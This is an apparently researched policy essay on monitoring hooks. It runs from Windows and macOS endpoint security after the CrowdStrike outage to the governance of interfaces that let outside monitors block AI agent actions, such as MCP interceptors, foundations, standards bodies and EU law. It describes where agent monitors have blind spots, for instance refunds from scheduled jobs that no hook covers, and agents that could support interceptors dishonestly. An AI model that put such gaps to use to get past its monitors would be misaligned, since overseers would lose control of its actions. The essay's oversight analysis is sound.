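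Concern about competition predates the platform. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, predicted that Microsoft would use the failure to argue for locking out all outside security vendors. Microsoft hasn't done so, and it developed the platform with its rivals' help. But it also wants customers for Defender, and in January 2026 it told Windows users that the built-in protection was "plenty" for many of them, as AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* reports.

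If Microsoft closed the kernel to other vendors but kept a Defender driver there, Defender would have the exclusive access that the 2009 undertaking was meant to prevent. Moving Defender entirely to the new platform would avoid this and give Microsoft a strong reason to fix whatever the platform lacked.

### Apple's private hooks

Apple has had LSM-style hooks in its kernel since 2007, but it reserved them for its own use. They came from TrustedBSD, a project led by Robert Watson to add stronger security to the FreeBSD operating system. Watson also studied the race conditions in system call wrappers. Unlike the original LSM, TrustedBSD's mandatory access control (MAC) framework was designed to run several policies together, and it refuses an operation if any policy denies it.

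Apple added the MAC framework to Mac OS X 10.5 and used it for its own protections, including the sandbox that confines apps. It told outside developers not to use it, because the hooks might change in any release. Security vendors could write kernel extensions, Apple's term for code loaded into the kernel, but the functions Apple supported for extensions let vendors intervene in fewer places. Apple could reserve the framework for itself because it had made no promise like Microsoft's.

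In 2019, Apple introduced system extensions, which run outside the kernel, in macOS 10.15 and began to phase out kernel extensions for the jobs that system extensions could do. According to Tom's Guide's *CrowdStrike CEO called to testify over disastrous global outage*, Apple notified developers in 2020 that they would lose kernel access. That year, macOS 11 stopped loading the affected kernel extensions by default. Mac owners can still allow some of them by changing their security settings, but a vendor can hardly rely on that for a mass-market product.

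### How Endpoint Security works

Apple's replacement for security vendors' kernel extensions is a framework called Endpoint Security. A vendor's program, called a client, connects to the framework and subscribes to specific types of event. macOS pauses the operation for an authorization event until the client responds, while a notification event only reports what has happened.

| Action | Can the client block it? | Can the client get a report? |
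|---|---|---|
| Starting a program | Yes | Yes |
| Opening a file | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming or deleting a file | Yes | Yes |
| Writing to a file that is already open | No | Yes |
| A process ending | No | Yes |
| A remote login through SSH | No | Yes, since macOS 13 |

The client answers most authorization events with "allow" or "deny". When a program opens a file, the client can also limit the kind of access, for instance by permitting reading but not writing. It can prevent changes to the file only at this point. If it lets a program open a document for writing and the program then fills the document with encrypted data, as ransomware does, the client finds out afterward from a notification. Asking the client to approve every write would probably slow the computer too much.

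Each authorization message includes a deadline, which can vary between messages. If the client doesn't answer in time, macOS kills it. This stops a faulty security product from freezing the computer, but it also removes the monitor when it is overloaded. The operation then presumably proceeds unless another client denies it. Notifications have no deadline. If the client falls too far behind, macOS drops some of them, and the client can detect the loss from gaps in the message numbers.

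A vendor must also ask Apple for an entitlement, a permission recorded in the client program's digital signature. Without it, the client cannot connect to the framework. The client must also run with administrator powers, and the Mac's owner or the company that manages the Mac must give the client access to the whole disk.

These conditions keep malware from posing as a security product. They also let Apple decide who can sell such a product for the Mac, and they mean that a mistake by Apple can disable everyone's monitors. In October 2022, an upgrade to macOS 13 left several security products without the disk access they needed, although the settings still showed it as granted. Apple had to issue a fix.

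### Stability against visibility

Moving out of the kernel changes what a security product can do and how much harm it can cause.

| | Windows kernel driver | Windows endpoint security platform | macOS Endpoint Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Almost anything in the kernel | The events Microsoft provides | The events Apple provides |
| What it can block | Operations at any supported hook | Events the platform supports | Authorization events |
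| What a crash can stop | The whole computer | Usually only the security product | Usually only the security product |

The platform owners' case starts with the risk of crashes. Every vendor with a kernel driver can crash every computer that runs its product, and customers can't easily judge which vendors are careful. A driver also gives attackers more privileged code to exploit. People blame Microsoft when Windows fails, as they did in 2024, so Microsoft has good reason to want control over what runs in its kernel. Stratechery asks whether malware on working computers is really a worse problem than computers that can't start.

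Vendors answer that a monitor outside the kernel sees only the events the platform owner chooses to expose. If an attack produces none of those events, the vendor has to wait for the next version of the system, while a kernel driver might catch it within days. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warns that less access could weaken protection. An attacker who gets into the kernel can also blind a monitor running outside it, though a driver in the same kernel wouldn't necessarily be safe either.

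Prince argued that relying on Microsoft alone for security would concentrate risk. CrowdStrike's mistake left more than 99% of Windows computers running, partly because customers use many different security products. If they all relied on Microsoft, a single mistake could affect nearly all of them. Some failures would also be harder to notice than a crash. Prince cited the theft of a Microsoft signing key, which may have let attackers read customers' e-mail. Stratechery concedes that Microsoft could crash every Windows computer with a bad update, but argues that no company has a stronger incentive to avoid it.

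Both sides tend to treat where vendors' code runs and who gets access to the replacement interface as a single decision. Running a vendor's code outside the kernel makes crashes less harmful, and the CrowdStrike failure is good evidence for doing so. It is much weaker evidence for letting the platform owner decide which vendors may use the replacement, or keep better access for its own product, because denying a rival a hook that Defender has doesn't make a computer more stable.

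Several facts would help to settle the rest:

- **Crash rates.** The 2024 failure was enormous but it was one event. Microsoft and Apple collect crash reports, and could publish how often security vendors' kernel code caused crashes before and after the change, alongside the figures for their own code.
- **Detection rates.** Products that will support both methods in 2027 make a direct test possible. Testers could run the same attacks against the same product with and without its kernel driver, including attacks that try to disable it. If the results were nearly equal, the vendors' main technical objection would be much weaker.
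- **The owner's own access.** Outside researchers could examine whether Defender still uses anything that its rivals can't. On macOS, Apple's use of the MAC framework already means that the access isn't equal.
- **Delays and refusals.** Vendors could publish how long Microsoft and Apple take to add an event they ask for, and Apple could publish how many requests for its entitlement it rejects and why. A long wait would matter most for an event that attackers were already exploiting.

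## Who should govern the agent interface

Nobody has authority over all agent frameworks, so each vendor controls the hooks in its own product. Several organizations are working on common hooks or on broader rules for agent security, but so far none can make a vendor adopt a hook.

One option is to let each vendor keep control of its own interface. A vendor's engineers know where their code can safely pause, and they can add a hook without asking anyone. When Docker's first tool hook missed automatically approved calls, Docker could add another. Agreeing on a standard too early might also lock in a poor design, since monitor builders still disagree about basics such as whether an interface needs a "hold" verdict.

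A second option is for an industry foundation or an open security project such as OWASP to maintain a common specification. Developers could then write a single version of their monitor that works with every framework adopting the specification, and they could take part in changing it. Vendors could still experiment, and the foundation or project could revise the specification much faster than a formal committee could.

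The strictest option is a formal standard that laws or purchasing rules require vendors to follow. The online shop is too small to bargain with the company that supplies its agent. But if governments and other large buyers refused to buy agents without a blocking hook, the shop would probably get the hook too.

### MCP's interceptors

MCP already has a process for agreeing on changes and a very large number of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries, after a fourfold increase in 2026.

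In November 2025, developers proposed that MCP add interceptors, which would let outside code check or change messages. Bloomberg (2026) argued for them at an MCP developers' conference. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI had each built their own mechanism, so each monitor needed a separate adapter for each platform.

Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* of April 2026 describes two types of interceptor. A validator inspects a message and passes or fails it, while a mutator changes the message. The working group plans hooks for tool calls and other MCP operations, rules for interceptor order, and an audit mode. It may also cover calls to the model, but it excludes the internal hooks of products such as Claude Code. A refund made through an MCP tool could therefore reach the shop's monitor in a standard form, but monitoring a refund made through a built-in shell tool would still depend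 on the vendor's own hooks.

Three of the group's four leads work at Bloomberg and one at Saxo Bank. Neither company mainly sells agents, so the leads have less reason to protect a particular platform. But their planned examples (removing personal data, checking formats and keeping audit logs) reflect what a bank needs and may not cover everything a safety researcher would want.

Progress has been slow. According to MCP Hangar's *SEP-1763 Interceptor Framework Compliance* (2026), the developers closed the original proposal in April 2026 and replaced it with a refined draft. The charter gives no target date for finishing it. WorkOS, a software company, reports that production systems already use the draft and that their experience is shaping it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* still treats interceptors as experimental, so any part of them may change at any time.

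To reach beta, an extension needs a formal proposal, a working implementation in one of MCP's official libraries, and approval from the core maintainers. To become stable, it needs a second proposal, a conformance test, and two independent implementations that work together, one for the agent's side and one for the tool server's. Even then, it stays off unless a developer turns it on, and each library's maintainers decide whether to support it.

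The project's leaders may not want MCP to go much further. Futurum Group's *MCP Dev Summit 2026*, an analyst's account of the April conference, reports that they ruled observability and governance out of the protocol's scope. But the interceptors group received its charter later that month. The project may be reconciling the two positions through an optional extension.

### Who decides in MCP, and who pays

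Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, not companies. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. They hold the role for life, according to the protocol's description of its roles, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules.

Linux also has one person with the final say, Linus Torvalds, but he had no security module of his own. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's lead maintainers, works at Anthropic, which sells agents. The core maintainers include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Clare Liguori, who works on the Kiro coding agent and the Strands Agents framework at Amazon (Model Context Protocol, *Welcoming Clare Liguori as Core Maintainer*, 2026). These people know what production agents need, but a vote for a new hook could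 create work for their employers or help a competitor. The rules at least require maintainers to record decisions, and the discussions behind them, where all maintainers can read them. Lead maintainers are also expected to explain their reasoning publicly.

The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 as a neutral home for MCP and other agent projects. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists what companies pay:

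| Membership | Annual fee for companies already in the Linux Foundation | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat, for eight members only; no places are open |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | Working groups, and nominations for committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | No vote or board seat |

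A Platinum fee buys influence over the foundation's budget and over which new projects it accepts, but not a vote on interceptors, because MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that each Platinum member has one representative on the committee that reviews new projects. If OWASP or Microsoft offered the foundation a standard for hooks, the eight Platinum members would have a large say in whether to accept it. University researchers who build monitors could join for free but would have no vote.

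Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works at Amazon. But the committee's meetings are open to observers, and members at every level can join the working groups. The foundation had 305 members by October 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* lists seven groups, none of which focuses mainly on hooks. The closest are Security and Privacy, whose chair works at Runlayer and co-chair at Google, and Observability and Traceability, led by people from Cisco and Datadog. Observability and Traceability works on tracing and audits, which could give a monitor good records of a refund without letting it stop one.

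The foundation can still turn one company's interface into a shared one. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common format for model requests, which it based on its own interface. A vendor with good hooks could contribute them in the same way.

### Security projects and formal standards

Several other organizations cover parts of the problem:

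| Organization | Who decides | Who pays | Are hooks in scope? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Volunteer project leaders, under a board that members elect | Members, donors and sponsors | Yes | The AOS draft and the Agent Control Standard |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Microsoft | Microsoft | Yes, through frameworks' existing hooks | Open-source code and a draft contract for adapters |
| Coalition for Secure AI | A board of sponsoring companies and a technical committee | Sponsors | Agent security in general | Guidance on secure agents and on MCP |
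| NIST, the US standards agency | The agency, after public comment | US taxpayers | Agent security and identity in general | A request for information on agent security and a paper on agent identity |
| CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies | National standards bodies | National bodies, the EU and companies that send experts | Human oversight and logging of high-risk AI | Standards to support the EU's AI Act, behind schedule |

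OWASP's work is the closest match for a mediation interface, but its roadmap postponed an agent that enforces refusals to a later version. Microsoft has a working toolkit that it hopes to move to a foundation, and it is talking to OWASP's agent community about this (Microsoft, 2026). Combining the two projects would make sense, because OWASP has a fuller list of events and Microsoft has working adapters. But neither project can add a hook that a framework lacks.

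The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, introduced its SAFE guidelines and a set of open agent-security tools in August 2026. Kerravala (2026) presents them in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* as a framework for companies that deploy AI. Such guidelines could persuade companies to ask for hooks, but developers who build monitors also need the events, fields and verdicts to be specified exactly.

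NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. Its standards are usually voluntary, but government purchasing can make them nearly compulsory. For example, US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must choose products that accredited laboratories have tested against a NIST standard, FIPS 140. This requirement gives vendors a strong reason to comply and buyers an independent check. However, certification is slow. Vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate, and an agent framework might release dozens of versions in that time.

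The European standards have been slow too. The European Commission asked for them in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, it proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### Who benefits from which hooks

Platform vendors often sell their own monitors. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) advertises guardrails and agent controls as part of the company's AI platform. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports that Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents, for $15 per user per month. If outside monitors got equally good hooks for free, some customers might not buy Microsoft's products. But better hooks could also help Microsoft by persuading cautious companies to start using agents.

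Security firms have the opposite incentive, since more access lets them sell more products. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third among priorities for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which tests AI security, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The paper discloses that both companies could profit from its recommendations. The experts chose the ranking, and RAND, a research organization, had reviewers without a financial interest check the work. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, though, so the ranking is useful but not entirely independent evidence.

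Broad access also reduces the privacy of the shop's customers. A refund monitor needs the order, the price and the amount, but a vendor might want every e-mail so it can use the data to improve its product. A standard could require each monitor to declare which hooks and fields it needs, and let the administrator refuse access to the rest.

Model providers have commercial and safety reasons to keep reasoning text private, and some of their employees help decide what goes into MCP. Those employees could support hooks for tool calls while keeping the reasoning field optional or limiting it to a summary. That may be sensible, but people with no stake in a provider should also help make the decision.

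### What existing law requires

European law contains several duties that come close to requiring a hook, but none clearly entitles an outside monitor to one.

The AI Act's strongest oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that a person can monitor it, override its output and stop it. Article 12 requires automatic logs. A vendor could meet both duties with its own control panel, stop button and log, without letting anyone else's software attach to the system. An agent that handles refunds for lamps would probably not count as high-risk.

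Article 25 is more promising because it requires a company that builds a high-risk system from other companies' components to have a written agreement with each supplier, covering the information and "technical access" the company needs to comply with the law. A bank that builds a credit agent on a commercial framework could argue that it needs a hook before each decision. But the right would belong to the bank, not the monitor's vendor, and most free, open-source components are exempt.

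The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them, but the law protects trade secrets and doesn't mention sharing a model's reasoning. The Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. These powers help a regulator investigate a model but don't give the shop a monitor that can stop refunds.

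Competition law might help more. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to share certain features of their operating systems and virtual assistants with other companies, free of charge and on the same terms as their own services. But it covers only products the Commission has designated, and their makers may take measures to protect the system's integrity. If a designated operating system let its maker's own security product inspect agents, rivals could have a good claim to the same access. A separate agent framework would normally fall outside the law.

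The EU's general rule against abuse of a dominant position covers more products. In the Android Auto case, Google refused to let an Italian app for charging electric cars work with its in-car system. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that such a refusal can be illegal when a company has opened its platform to outside developers, even if the app could survive without access. If the interface the app needs doesn't exist, the company may have to create it within a reasonable time, unless that is technically impossible or would endanger the platform. The company can charge a fair price for creating it.

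A monitor's vendor could use similar reasoning against a dominant agent platform that accepts outside tools but refuses outside monitors. The vendor would first have to prove that the platform is dominant, which is difficult while so many companies sell agents. A case can also take years; the Italian company asked for access in 2018. American courts are usually even more reluctant to make a company cooperate with its competitors.

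### The four needs

A governance model should be able to add a hook quickly after an incident, give outside monitors fair access, provide for independent testing and offer a remedy when a vendor removes a hook. The three options have different strengths:

| Need | Each vendor decides | Foundation or open project | Formal standard with legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hook after an incident | Possible in the next release | Quick as an experiment, slow as a stable standard | Usually years |
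| Fair access | At the vendor's discretion | Anyone can use the specification, but vendors can ignore it | The law can require it |
| Independent testing | Only if the vendor agrees | Shared tests, which vendors may run themselves | Accredited laboratories can run the tests |
| Remedy for removal | Complain or change products | A notice period and a public process | A regulator or court can intervene |

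Suppose attackers find that the shop's agent can issue refunds from scheduled jobs, and that no hook covers those jobs. The vendor could release a fix within days, but other frameworks might have the same gap. MCP's naming rules let a company publish such a fix as its own extension, under an internet domain it owns, without approval from the core maintainers. If the extension works, others can copy it, and the MCP project can later turn it into a shared standard.

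MCP can add features quickly when large vendors want them. MCP Apps, an extension for interactive displays, launched in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI developed it together from earlier work by OpenAI and independent developers, and according to Nalley, ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code all supported it. Interceptors were first proposed two months before that launch and are still experimental. The difference suggests that a foundation's speed depends heavily on what its most powerful participants want, though it doesn't prove that vendors are stalling, because security hooks may be harder to design.

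Publishing the specification isn't enough to ensure fair access, because the vendor can still leave interceptors out or turn them off. But tool providers have some leverage, because MCP lets a server refuse a client that lacks an extension the server requires. If interceptors became stable, a payment provider could refuse refund requests from any agent that didn't support them. An agent could still support interceptors without using them honestly, so the provider should also run its own check.

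Independent testing has started, but on a narrower question. The Model Context Protocol project now requires conformance tests before a proposed change to the standard becomes final, and its experimental Go library for interceptors includes a file on how well the library conforms. Such tests can show that software sends the right messages in the right order, but not that every refund triggers a message. To show that, someone outside the vendor would have to run the conformance test proposed earlier and repeat it for new versions. A laboratory certificate that takes a year would be of little use, so a formal standard should specify the test and let approved testers run it automatically on each release.

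### When a hook disappears

A vendor can remove a hook deliberately or break it in an update, and the shop might not notice until a fraudulent refund goes through. Under its contract, Microsoft keeps its adapters' older integration methods working for at least two minor releases after deprecating them. That might mean a year or a few weeks, depending on how often Microsoft releases new versions.

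MCP features used to be removed with even less warning. In March 2025, the protocol added a way to send several requests in one batch, and this was removed in June with no transition period. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) lists a formal policy on removals among the main changes in the July 2026 release.

*Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets out new rules for retiring features. A proposal must give reasons and either describe how to switch to a replacement or state that users don't need to do anything. After the core maintainers approve it, users normally have at least twelve months before the feature can be removed. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if the feature has a security flaw that attackers are exploiting or that an advisory has described, and no other fix exists. Anyone can propose restoring a deprecated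 feature, but the lead maintainers can veto the decision.

MCP's logging feature may be an early test. The Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of MCP versions lists it among the features proposed for retirement and recommends OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does, instead. A monitor that relies on MCP's log messages would have time to switch.

This policy covers only the core of MCP, so it wouldn't protect interceptors while they remain an extension. It also doesn't apply to a vendor that stops supporting a feature still in the standard. For now, the shop's best protection is probably its contract, which could require a year's notice before the vendor removes a blocking hook and let the shop leave without penalty if the vendor doesn't comply. A small shop may not get those terms, but a bank or a government might, and a standard contract clause would let smaller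 customers ask for the same.

### What would favor one option

The case for leaving hooks to vendors would be much stronger if adapters were reliable and took little time to build. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same ten policies to support on five frameworks, then measuring how many hours the teams spend and how many policies work the same way on all five. Microsoft's experience with ten frameworks suggests that the results would be poor, but that is only one company.

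A foundation or open project would look like a better choice to govern the interface if competing vendors adopted the same blocking hooks within a year or so, applied them to built-in tools as well as MCP tools, and passed independently run tests. It would be useful to know how many widely used agents let an outside monitor stop a refund through the common interface, and how many leave that interface on by default. The number of member companies is much weaker evidence.

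Legal requirements would be easier to justify if vendors supported the common specification but kept the best hooks for their own monitors, or if an investigation found that a vendor had refused a hook that would have prevented serious harm. They would also make more sense once new versions of the leading frameworks stopped needing different hooks. Until then, a detailed legal standard could be out of date before it took effect. A law could require results, such as the ability to block irreversible actions and independent tests of that ability, and leave message formats to a body that can change them faster.
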